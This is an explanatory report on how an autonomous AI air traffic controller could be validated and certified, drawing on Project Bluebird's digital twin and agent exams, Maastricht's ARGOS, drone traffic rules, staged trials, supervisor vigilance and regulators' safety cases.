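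The flight model starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. For an aircraft at constant speed, its central equation is roughly:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × speed ÷ weight

BADA has one set of performance values for each type of aircraft, but aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently because of their weight, their airline's procedures and their pilots. The Bluebird researchers used recorded flights to correct BADA's values for thrust, drag and speed, and to measure how much these vary. The twin draws a new set of values for each aircraft, so two Boeing 737s given the same instruction may descend at different rates. The twin also moves aircraft using a "true" wind that differs slightly from the forecast, and gives the agent only the forecast.

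The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real time. At that speed, a thousand computers would need almost seven years to complete the 3 billion hours of testing calculated earlier.

### Checking the twin against real flights

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what the project would have to show before anyone relied on the twin. It uses an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to the evidence for it. The main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents, and the argument for it has four parts.

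| Part | What the researchers compare | Example of a remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data | NATS's records with requirements for completeness, accuracy and timeliness | Some records show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready" |
| Virtual airspace | Replayed flights with the original records | The twin cannot yet represent holding patterns |
| Flight prediction | Simulated flights with replayed ones, along the route, sideways and vertically | Nobody has set a limit for some of the most important errors |
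| Connection to agents | Messages sent with messages received, ideally within one radar update | An agent and the twin may affect each other in ways that separate checks miss |

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin meets this standard, which concerns accuracy, not safety. They also exclude military and police flights and aircraft in emergencies from the data.

The published evidence is most detailed for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft type in this airspace. Pepper and colleagues compared a week of recorded descents from July 2019 with two predictions, one from BADA and one from the twin's average settings.

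| Average error in descent | BADA | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 23 knots | 17 knots |
| Rate of descent | 1,009 feet per minute | 566 feet per minute |

This is a large improvement, but an aircraft with a sustained error of 566 feet per minute would be 1,000 feet from its predicted height in less than two minutes. The test week also falls within the three months from which the flight model's training data came, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model works in winter or in more recent traffic.

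The range of simulated descents matters more than the average for an agent that has to cope with uncertainty. The researchers used two measures to compare how long real and simulated 737s took to finish descending. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, was 0.158, so at some point the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the simulated times would have to shift to match the real ones, was 32 seconds.

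Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these figures and were guided at first by whether the curves looked alike. A regulator could set one later, but even a strict limit would do little to check rare events. Suppose one real flight in 10,000 takes ten minutes longer to descend than any simulated flight. Leaving those flights out changes the first measure by at most 0.0001 and the second by about 0.06 seconds. A twin could therefore match recorded traffic almost perfectly by both measures and still omit the descents most likely to surprise a controller.

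Experienced controllers can find other kinds of error. Karp and Iannotta, writing in Aerospace America, describe an early trial in which an agent controlled recorded traffic over London between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers pointed out that some aircraft would not have entered where the digital twin placed them, and that one sector had the wrong shape.

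### Two agents take the trainee exam

Carvell and colleagues gave two agents a version of the exam that trainees take at the end of NATS's five-month basic course. The exam uses a fictional sector called Medway. The agents' developers could practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises were hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded four competencies: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). A separate assessor then read the reports and gave each competency a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

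Trainees also have to pass in communication and in human factors, which includes recovering from a mistake. The researchers left both out. The agents could send several instructions at the same moment, which is impossible on a radio frequency. They did not have to check readbacks, negotiate with neighbouring sectors or verify the altitude reported by an arriving aircraft. The missing altitude check matters because a wrong but plausible altitude was one of the most dangerous faults in the failure analysis.

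One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. The other, Falcon, represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly varies these to find a safe and efficient plan.

| Agent and date of exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
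| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a fixed constraint. Its paths were efficient but did not resemble the techniques instructors teach. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its exit level, and one of those misses was large enough to affect two other sectors. Its developers changed the rules to identify conflicts earlier and give exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft left at the right level.

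In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation service providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason for the first results. The researchers had to make one agent plan less far ahead so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with longer-term planning. Cannon attributes this to limited processing power rather than the design. That distinction would not help with certification, because a Level A program must finish its calculations in time on the computer it will use in operation.

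### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Both agents failed on safety, although neither lost separation between aircraft. The assessors reported that Falcon had not ensured separation in several situations, and Hawk's report listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

An agent keeps separation if the aircraft stay far enough apart. It ensures separation if they would have stayed apart without further instruction, even with a slow climb, a strong wind or a late response from a pilot. Suppose BAW123 is at 28,000 feet and the agent clears it to climb to 34,000, through the level of AEU666 at 31,000. The aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other in two and a half minutes.

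| BAW123's rate of climb | Height after 2.5 minutes | Vertical distance from AEU666 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet per minute | 33,000 feet | 2,000 feet above |
| 1,000 feet per minute | 30,500 feet | 500 feet below |

If BAW123 climbs quickly, the two aircraft stay twice the required distance apart. But the agent's clearance is the same whether BAW123 climbs quickly or slowly, and only the quick climb makes it safe. To ensure separation, the agent could stop BAW123 at 30,000 feet until the aircraft had passed each other, or turn AEU666 first and wait for the turn to take effect. Hawk's unsafe clearance seems to have been this kind of error, because the assessor noted that Hawk gave the necessary headings only afterwards.

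The distinction is especially important in the exam exercises, where the twin runs without random variation to match the college's simulator. An aircraft given the same instructions in the same conditions always climbs in the same way. An agent could therefore repeat the risky clearance a thousand times in that exercise without losing separation, and a program that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks.

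Seven faults in 90 minutes is about one every 13 minutes. Few would lead to an accident, but they would matter most if an autonomous system stopped working and left its aircraft following their last instructions.

Part of this judgement can be automated. Keane and colleagues describe a measure called technical safety, which projects each aircraft's path with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether the aircraft would stay separated if they received no further instructions. Developers could use it to search millions of simulated hours for the fault that instructors found by watching three exercises.

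### Were the grades and the exercises reliable?

The grades depend on the instructors' judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested how well instructors agree. They took 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The instructors agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

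This is far better than chance, but it still allows two competent instructors to disagree on a borderline candidate. It also measures only whether instructors agree, not whether they are right. They have years of experience with trainees' mistakes, but all of them could overlook a mistake that only a machine would make.

The researchers also checked that the twin reproduced the exam faithfully. They fed it instructions that trainees had given on the college's simulator and compared the aircraft's paths in the two systems. They counted an aircraft as accurate if its error stayed within 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically.

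| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 miles | 37 feet |

The average errors are small, but the limits allow larger ones. Two aircraft that were each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions could account for the whole 5-mile minimum separation, so the researchers examined the aircraft outside the limits by hand to check that their errors had not created or removed a conflict. The comparison is good evidence that agents and trainees faced nearly the same exam, but both sets of paths came from simulators, so it is not evidence about real aircraft.

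### What a pass would be worth

A pass would show that an agent can handle the main kinds of conflict in a small, well-designed sector, to a standard that instructors recognise. It would provide very little evidence about how often the agent fails. By the formula for failure-free testing, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no more than about two losses an hour. The exercises are harder than ordinary traffic, which makes a pass somewhat more impressive, but no reasonable allowance for difficulty would bring that upper limit near the rates that Level A requires.

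NATS accepts an equally short exam for human trainees because it is only an early step. Those who pass go on to more advanced training and then handle real traffic beside a qualified controller before working alone. The exam also relies on much that examiners already know about people. If a trainee separates two crossing aircraft correctly, an examiner can reasonably expect them to understand a slightly different crossing, doubt an impossible altitude and ask for help when confused. An agent may do none of these things unless its developers provided for them, and three exercises would seldom reveal which abilities it lacks.

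An undetected weakness can also affect more sectors when the controller is automated. A trainee's bad habit affects one sector during that person's shifts, and colleagues may notice and correct it. If a provider installs the same agent in 32 sectors, all of them have the same weakness at once.

Repeated exams are also a problem, because developers gradually fit an agent to the exam when they revise it in response to an examiner's comments and enter it again. NATS has 12 versions of its assessment, which is enough for a trainee who needs a second attempt but too few for a developer who releases a revised agent every month.

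An automated agent can also repeat each exercise thousands of times with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays, whereas a trainee can sit only a few exercises. Such a test would measure how much uncertainty the agent can tolerate and expose clearances that worked only because an aircraft climbed quickly. Carvell and colleagues plan to design exercises that use the twin's random variation.

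### Later agents

By January 2026 the project had developed five agents that Pepper and colleagues considered mature, but the latest grades it has published appear to be Hawk's from August 2025. According to NATS (2026), a platform based on the twin also supported its assessments of trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mallard that addresses Hawk's main weakness. Before Mallard gives an instruction, it simulates the next hour in the twin with varied winds and slow pilots. It also checks that aircraft would stay apart for 15 minutes if communication failed. If it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions in a fixed order, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one lower, and simulates the whole sector again after each change. If no combination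 works, it sends the aircraft to free levels and calls for a human controller, which the researchers count as a failure.

Mallard works only where aircraft follow predefined routes with parallel lanes, which leaves few enough choices to search. Controllers who reviewed its logic found it familiar, and Mallard resolved conflicts in early tests on a few exercises, but it has not yet been tested on the full exam. Speed may be a problem, because the twin needs 72 seconds to simulate an hour of traffic in one sector and Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Mallard would probably need a simpler and less accurate flight model.

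Testing Mallard in the twin also introduces a common cause of failure. If the twin makes 737s descend too quickly, Mallard will plan for descents that are too fast, and the simulated aircraft will behave as planned. An instruction that might be dangerous in real airspace would therefore appear safe in the test. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the twin would affect Mallard's decisions. A fair test would need a second simulator with an independently developed flight model.

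Another agent uses reinforcement learning and a small neural network. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an imagined future trial in which the agent has qualified through the trainee exam, but later raises the question of whether it should take the exam at all. The study also identifies a practical problem with moving out of simulation: the agent learned from complete and accurate data, whereas live radar data can be late, noisy or briefly missing, and both the agent and its supervisor might fail to notice.

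Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version of the twin, released with a competition for agents from outside the project. This lets independent researchers look for faults in both the agents and the simulator.

### What Level A evidence would require

An imperfect simulator can still reveal faults. If an agent gives a clearly unsafe clearance in a realistic situation, its developers have something to correct even if the simulated climb rates are slightly wrong. Showing that dangerous clearances are extremely rare is much harder, because the result doesn't cover situations the simulator leaves out.

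Keane and colleagues accept that using the twin to support live operations would require stricter limits and a safety case, including a search for ways the twin could fail. They also suggest judging it by its larger errors instead of its average error. For example, the developer might have to show that at most one predicted height in 100,000 is wrong by more than 500 feet. The regulator would need to agree to that limit before seeing the results.

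Rare events would need their own validation. A developer needs roughly 100 examples of an event to estimate its frequency to within about 20%, so even 20 million recorded flights could support such an estimate only for events that affect at least one flight in 200,000. If an event never appears in those records, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about one flight in 7 million. For anything rarer, the developer would have to combine the frequencies of separate events and justify treating them as independent.

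Researchers currently set up events such as radio failures and cabin decompressions in the twin by hand. Language models can help create varied traffic. Keane and colleagues report that GPT-5, after automatic feedback on its errors, produced every requested combination of aircraft and routes in a set of simple tests. But a scenario that matches the request may still be unlike anything in real airspace, and the request does not indicate how often the situation occurs. Developers would need incident reports, equipment records and trials with airline crews in flight simulators to supply realistic frequencies and responses.

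The simulator would probably also need to be qualified as a tool. DO-330, the tool standard that accompanies DO-178C and DO-278A, requires less of a tool that can only miss an error than of one that can introduce an error into the product. A simulator used only for testing is the first kind. Qualification would show that the simulator meets its specification, for instance that it correctly calculates a descent from a given thrust and drag. The developer would still have to show that the specification describes real aircraft, and Pepper and colleagues know of no detailed standard for doing this with a digital twin or a learned flight model in air traffic management.

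An agent like Mallard would face a stricter requirement because it runs the twin while controlling traffic, which would make the twin part of the operational system rather than a tool. Unless an independent monitor checked every instruction, the twin would probably need AL 1, and its learned flight model would then exceed EASA's 2024 limit.

The developer must also keep the simulator unchanged during a series of tests, or show that each change leaves the earlier results valid. This conflicts with the project's plan to improve predictions by continuously adjusting the flight model to live radar data. Keane and colleagues note that current certification processes do not accept models that learn in this way. A developer could instead use the live data to build a better version, freeze it and validate it again, but would then have to decide which of the agent's earlier tests to repeat.

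## How could it be tried in real airspace by stages?

After simulation, an automated controller has to work with real radar data and real crews. A provider could introduce it in five stages that gradually move authority from the human controller to the machine.

| Stage | New evidence | Protection | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial: the system decides but sends nothing | How it copes with live data | No instruction reaches an aircraft | Reviewers find no unsafe instruction in 30,000 | It misses a fault in the data |
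| Advice: the controller may use its suggestions | How real aircraft respond to its choices | The controller issues every instruction | Another 30,000 suggestions are all safe | A controller accepts an unsafe suggestion |
| Veto: the system acts unless the controller stops it | Whether it can run a sector continuously | The controller and an independent monitor | Vetoes no longer prevent any conflicts | Controllers miss errors that testers plant |
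| On call: a controller takes over after an alarm | Whether aircraft stay apart until then | The monitor, a fallback and the controller | 300 surprise drills all end in time | One takeover comes too late |
| No controller | How often rare failures occur | The monitor, the fallback and TCAS | A clean year permits slightly more traffic | The system causes a loss of separation |

These criteria are illustrative. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, nobody has tried a reinforcement learning agent in live air traffic control, so a trial board would have no precedent for deciding when to continue or stop. If none of 30,000 instructions were unsafe, the board could conclude with 95% confidence that the agent gives at most one unsafe instruction in 10,000, but reviewing them at one minute each would take 500 hours.

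The same case study describes a hypothetical advice trial in a London sector, with a dedicated safety officer, observers from the UK regulator and a record of every suggestion and response. A busy controller may accept a suggestion simply because it looks reasonable, so acceptance alone would be weak evidence. For a sample of conflicts, controllers could write down their own solutions before seeing the system's.

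A controller could realistically veto the system's instructions only in light traffic. In a busy sector with twenty aircraft, the system would send 450 instructions an hour, or one every 8 seconds, which leaves the controller little time to understand and judge each one. With three aircraft, it would send about 68 an hour, or one every 53 seconds.

With a controller on call, the provider has to know how long a takeover takes. If the controller takes over in time in all 300 surprise drills, the provider can again be 95% confident that fewer than one takeover in 100 is too slow. At one drill a night, 300 drills would take ten months in a single sector. The system should keep running in the background during each drill, so that a slow response endangers nobody.

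### Bluebird's planned shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the aircraft follow the human controller's instructions. Suppose the system would turn AEU666, but the controller stops BAW123's climb instead. From then on, the radar shows the result of the controller's decision, so the trial doesn't test how the system would handle the consequences of its own.

Project Bluebird planned to avoid this problem in a trial set for 2026. Karp and Iannotta describe a one-way flow of live data from the London control centre at Swanwick to the project's digital twin. An agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Errors in the twin's flight model would affect this trial too.

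The trial does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026, as the partners have announced no results. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two prizes for the project but doesn't mention a live trial. An interview published by CANSO mentions a "live trial" that the agents failed, but that was the exam at NATS's training college.

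The project's aims have also become more modest. In 2021, NATS wanted an AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials, working with controllers. The Turing Institute later told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate", and that after the shadow trial the project would explore nearer-term uses, such as advising controllers.

### Where to begin

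Airspace is low-risk if a mistake is unlikely to bring two aircraft together and there is time to correct it. If there are few aircraft, a fallback has room to move them. At high altitude there is no terrain to hit, and TCAS can issue all its instructions. Data link and reliable transponders make it easier to check what crews are doing, and wide spacing gives everyone more time.

These features make a collision less likely but no less severe, so the clearance function would still belong at AL 1. Severity could fall only if nobody were on board and the aircraft were unlikely to hit people on the ground or another occupied aircraft.

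| Airspace | Main advantages | Main dangers | Relevance to busy sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet upper sectors at night | Few aircraft, high and well equipped | Passengers; a storm or diversion can suddenly add work | High: same aircraft, equipment and procedures |
| Oceanic airspace | Wide spacing and steady cruising | Passengers; slower communication | Low: few climbs or crossing paths |
| Small airports without towers | Few aircraft, with few people in each | Aircraft converge near the ground, some without transponders | Low: a different task |
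| Drone corridors | Nobody on board | People below and crewed aircraft passing through | Low: drones can stop or land |

Quiet upper sectors at night are the best choice for a trial in which the system controls aircraft, because the results would be the most useful later. Oceanic airspace would suit an earlier trial in which the system only gives advice. NATS is involved in an advisory trial there, though its purpose is to avoid contrails. Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* describes AI forecasts that will be used to suggest small altitude changes in Shanwick, the oceanic airspace west of Britain and Ireland, on 20 to 40 days in each of two winters from 2026. Controllers will pass on the changes through their normal channels, and International Airport Review reports that the tests will take place when traffic is lighter. The AI will not separate aircraft, but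 the same precautions would suit a trial of a system that did.

### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL originally intended ARGOS to be able to control traffic during the quiet hours between 01:00 and 03:00, according to its *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre controls aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany, and handled 1.83 million flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

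ARGOS tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, let it climb as soon as possible and keep it high for as long as possible, without creating a conflict. According to Hendrickx in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, it must predict at least 5 nautical miles between aircraft now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The margin grows because predictions are less certain further ahead. In the 2019 version, the last two figures were 5.5 and 6.5 miles.

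ARGOS would send instructions by data link and check them against data from the aircraft. After clearing BAW123 to 31,000 feet, it would read the altitude the crew had selected on the autopilot. If they had acknowledged 31,000 but selected 35,000, ARGOS could respond before the aircraft climbed too far. This is a better check than a readback, though it still depends on the aircraft's equipment. The design also includes a machine-learned model for climb rates and speeds, which would exceed EASA's 2024 limit if the AL 1 function depended on it.

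Maastricht has chosen "Path B", under which it would fully automate simple traffic first and then gradually extend the system to harder traffic. Hendrickx argues that the alternative, "Path A", which automates every sector a little at a time, inevitably leads to a stage in which the machine makes most decisions and people monitor it. Under Path B, controllers would keep the complex flights, with ARGOS suggesting solutions. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* likewise describes a system that proposes solutions to controllers and could carry them out itself under certain conditions, such as at night.

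ARGOS was still in development in 2026. In May, EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids to supply a programmer for ARGOS's controller display, preferably with experience of software at SWAL 3 or equivalent. That preference applies to the display and does not show what level EUROCONTROL intends for the function that chooses instructions. EUROCONTROL does not appear to have announced a date for live use. ARGOS has already been used in training to control a neighbouring sector in the simulator, according to SESAR Deployment Manager's *AirSpace World 2023*. Controllers at Maastricht have had a separate decision-support tool since March 2024, according to TU Delft (2024).

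Dividing traffic between ARGOS and a controller is difficult. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, tested several ways of doing it in simulators with Maastricht controllers. Most of the controllers rejected giving the automation its own sector. They preferred to share a sector, with flights divided according to how they interacted with other flights.

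Sharing a sector between the automation and a human controller would complicate the safety case. If the automation controls ten of twenty aircraft, 45 of the 190 pairs are entirely automated, 45 are entirely human and 100 are mixed. In a mixed pair, such as BAW123 under the automation and AEU666 under the controller, each side might wait for the other to act, or both might turn their aircraft towards the same empty space. After a year without incidents, it would be hard to tell how much of the safety came from the controller. Giving the automation its own sector would produce much clearer evidence, even if controllers liked it less.

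### Automated traffic services for drones

Drone operations have come closest to traffic management without controllers, but most of that management happens before takeoff. In strategic deconfliction, an operator submits a planned route and time, and an automated service rejects any plan that would put two drones in the same block of airspace at the same time. If one drone has a corridor from 10:00 to 10:05, another drone can't use it at 10:03 and must wait on the ground or take a different route. Jets already in the air don't have the option of waiting on the ground.

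In the European Union, Regulation 2021/664 has provided a legal basis for these services since January 2023. It lets member states designate "U-space", airspace where drones must use certified automated services. The required services are remote identification, warnings about restricted areas, information on nearby traffic, and flight authorisation, which includes the check for overlapping plans. Where U-space lies inside controlled airspace, human controllers keep crewed aircraft and drones apart by opening and closing parts of the U-space. Planning is therefore automated, but controllers still handle the task where a mistake could endanger passengers.

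The American equivalent is still a proposal, which the FAA made in August 2025. It consists of Part 108, for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, and Part 146, for the companies that supply automated services to them. NBAA (2025) explains that Part 108 would require operators to hold a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate for larger aircraft, complex operations or flights over people. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that, under Part 146, the FAA would certify the service provider and separately authorise each service, such as strategic deconfliction. A drone operator could run its own service if it obtained the same approval.

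The most disputed part concerns crewed aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Its pilot might never see the drone, so the rule would work only if the drone's equipment or operator noticed the aircraft without that broadcast. The FAA reopened comments on this part in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

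The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December.

In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Keeping the drones' routes apart could not have prevented this, because an automated traffic service can protect drones only from obstacles in its data.

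### What a quiet year would prove

Suppose a provider runs ten quiet sectors without a controller, day and night, for a year. Each sector always contains three aircraft, and no aircraft loses separation. Three aircraft form three pairs, while the twenty aircraft in a busy sector form 190. If each pair is equally likely to conflict and the busy sector has ten conflicts an hour, a quiet sector has about one every six hours.

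| Unit | Total in the year | Highest failure rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 87,660 | 1 in 29,000 hours |
| Flight hours | 263,000 | 1 in 88,000 flight hours |
| Conflicts | 13,800 | 1 in 4,600 conflicts |

EUROCONTROL's limit for air traffic management is about one accident in 65 million flight hours, so this record is more than 700 times too short to support it. The record is more useful for checking the fault tree, which assumed that the controller fails in one conflict in 10,000. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 conflicts without a failure, or a little over two years of the same trial. If the sectors ran automatically only between 01:00 and 03:00, collecting that many conflicts would take 26 years.

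### Why the result does not carry over to busy airspace

The number of pairs among n aircraft is n(n − 1) ÷ 2, so doubling heavy traffic roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts between two aircraft. The number of possible groups of three or more grows even faster.

| Aircraft in the sector | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
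| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |

A single busy sector would take 58 days to accumulate as much exposure to pairs of aircraft as the whole trial. If the failure rate per pair stayed the same, a year without a loss of separation in the ten quiet sectors would be compatible with one every 19 days in the busy sector.

In just over three days, the busy sector would give the system as much exposure to groups of three aircraft, where solving one conflict can create another, as the quiet sectors would in a year. The quiet sectors never contained four aircraft at once, so the trial would provide no evidence about how the system handles groups of four.

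Flight levels and one-way routes keep many pairs of aircraft apart, so real conflicts may increase more slowly than the number of pairs. A provider could measure this from recorded traffic. It would still have to show that the system solves crowded conflicts as reliably as isolated ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that the system does. Controllers in the Delft experiments judged a flight's complexity mostly by its possible interactions with other flights. In heavy traffic, the system also has less free airspace and less time to correct a bad choice.

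The provider could instead add traffic gradually. If it raised the number of aircraft by a quarter at each step, it would need nine steps to go from three aircraft to twenty. At a year per step, this would take nine years, and a major software change could require repeating some steps.

### Supervisors who rarely intervene

A person who supervises a reliable system gets little practice at correcting it. If one instruction in 10,000 were unsafe, a controller who supervises a quiet sector for 1,500 hours a year would see about ten unsafe instructions a year. If the rate fell to one in a million, the controller would see about one every ten years and would have to recognise it immediately.

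Psychologists have long known that attention fades during such work. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the hardest cases. The Delft thesis lists skill loss, boredom, poor awareness of the traffic and sudden peaks in workload as well-documented effects of gradually automating every flight.

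Something similar happened at Maastricht during the pandemic, when traffic collapsed. According to Hendrickx's slides, controllers found their work boring, and the centre used intensive training to keep them competent. This evidence is only suggestive, because those controllers still made the decisions themselves. No automated sector exists, so nobody has observed controllers supervising one for years.

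Controllers supervising the system can also create conflicts by overriding safe instructions. Suppose a controller catches 80% of unsafe instructions but overrides one safe instruction in 1,000, and one in 100 of these overrides creates a conflict. Suppose also that a controller working without the system would create two conflicts per 100,000 instructions.

| Version of the system | Conflicts per 100,000 instructions, system alone | With a supervisor |
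|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 3 |
| Improved | 1 | 1.2 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a system with a supervisor who can veto it could be less safe than an ordinary controller early in a programme, and slightly less safe than the system alone once it has improved.

Maastricht's approach is to fully automate simple traffic so that controllers don't have to watch a machine all night, but somebody must still deal with an emergency or a failure. EUROCONTROL claimed in 2019 that ARGOS would be able to bring a controller back into the situation when necessary. Doing so is one of the hardest parts of the design, and a trial would have to test it with unannounced drills.

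Controllers could also stay in practice by spending most of their shifts controlling busy sectors themselves and only a few hours supervising, with regular simulator sessions for rare failures. This should preserve their general skills, but it may not keep them attentive on a quiet night.

Testers could also measure supervisors' attention by planting unsafe instructions that appear on the controller's screen but never reach an aircraft. If supervisors caught all of 300 planted errors, the provider could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in 100 similar errors. But supervisors who expect planted errors may watch more carefully, so the provider would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on the veto.

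## What would a regulator need before approving it?

The provider would combine its test results, proofs and trial records in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the system can control ten named sectors, with up to twelve aircraft in each, at least as safely as the current service does. The provider would then divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence could support each of them directly.

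One of the smaller claims would be that dangerous clearances do not reach aircraft. Testing a monitor with invented mistakes would support this claim only if those mistakes resemble the ones the controller makes, so a regulator should examine that resemblance more closely than the calculations based on the test results.

A long safety case can still be inadequate. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the company that wrote its safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An independent assessor with enough time to read the evidence might have noticed the open hazards.

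### What the regulator should ask for

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists questions for authorities to raise early with applicants. The questions apply to any use of AI in aviation, so the right-hand column below adds what they would mean for a system without controllers.

| Subject | EASA's questions, in short | What the applicant would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | What may the system decide, and what should nobody use it for? | Limits on sectors, traffic, weather and aircraft equipment |
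| Safety | Does the evidence cover abnormal and extreme conditions? | A test or proof for every entry in the failure analysis |
| AI assurance | How did the developer choose, label and protect the data? | The data and the trained model, as well as reports about them |
| Human role | Is it realistic, and who is responsible for a decision? | A named organisation for each decision, and a person to handle emergencies |
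| Monitoring | How will the provider detect worse performance, changed data or an attack? | Thresholds, and the action that follows each one |
| Authority's access | What expertise, documents and test evidence does the authority need? | A working copy of the system and the simulator |

A regulator who only reads reports sees only the tests that the developer chose to run. With a working copy, the regulator's own engineers could set exercises that the developer has never seen. Few authorities employ enough specialists to do this, and EASA suggests that authorities decide early which parts they can review themselves and which need an independent assessor.

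HUCAN, a SESAR research project, proposes asking such questions throughout the design instead of at the end. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe a seven-step cycle in *HUCAN* that a project repeats as its design matures. The team sets its criteria, describes the whole operation including the people in it, and lists the conditions that can vary, from ordinary reaction times to rare failures. It uses these to construct critical scenarios, assesses them and weighs the results together. If the answer is too uncertain, the last step is to improve the data or the methods and assess again.

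The assessment covers ten areas of performance, including liability and accountability. Suppose flight AEU666 turns 40 seconds late and comes too close to BAW123. The team would estimate how often this might happen and work out who would be responsible. Projects usually leave the question of responsibility to lawyers after an accident.

Experts, including EASA staff, considered the method sound and useful, but developers found it difficult to apply and asked for practical instructions. The method also includes nothing for learning assurance, the hardest part of the approval file. Lanzi and colleagues warn against applying standards written for supervised learning to reinforcement learning, which needs its own assurance methods.

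### Limits and monitoring after approval

An approval would have to state what happens when traffic reaches a limit. If the system may control twelve aircraft and a thirteenth is approaching, the neighbouring sector must be able to keep it. An emergency could also bring in an aircraft that nobody can refuse, so the developer would need to test the system with more traffic than the approval normally allows.

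After approval, the provider has to watch for signs that the system is less safe than was assumed in the safety case. If the approved rate is one loss of separation per 10,000 hours, ten sectors running all year should have about nine. If the regulator orders an investigation whenever the yearly count reaches 15, a system that meets the approved rate will be investigated by chance in about 3% of years. But if the true rate doubles, the count will still stay below 15 in about one year in four.

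Counting smaller errors gives an earlier warning. In the busy sector described above, the monitor would reject a dangerous instruction about once every 22 hours, or 32 times in 30 days. If the main controller started making twice as many dangerous mistakes, the monthly count would rise to about 65, far more than chance could explain. The regulator could require the provider to report that count and to reduce traffic automatically if the count passed a set level.

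Human controllers also report mistakes that no instrument has detected, often under schemes that protect them from punishment. An autonomous system makes no such reports, so the provider would have to replace them with reports from pilots and neighbouring centres, and with regular reviews of ordinary traffic.

### Why retraining reopens the approval

EASA considers a machine-learning model's behaviour inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. When a programmer corrects ordinary code, engineers can trace which requirements and tests the change affects. Retraining can alter every weight in a model, and engineers have no equivalent way to trace which decisions will change.

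Suppose a provider retrains its approved model to handle storms better, and the new version gives the same instruction as the old one in 99.9% of situations. A busy sector sends 450 instructions an hour, so the new version would give a different instruction about once every two hours. Many of these changes may be improvements, but the regulator would need evidence that none of them is dangerous, and the old version's record provides little.

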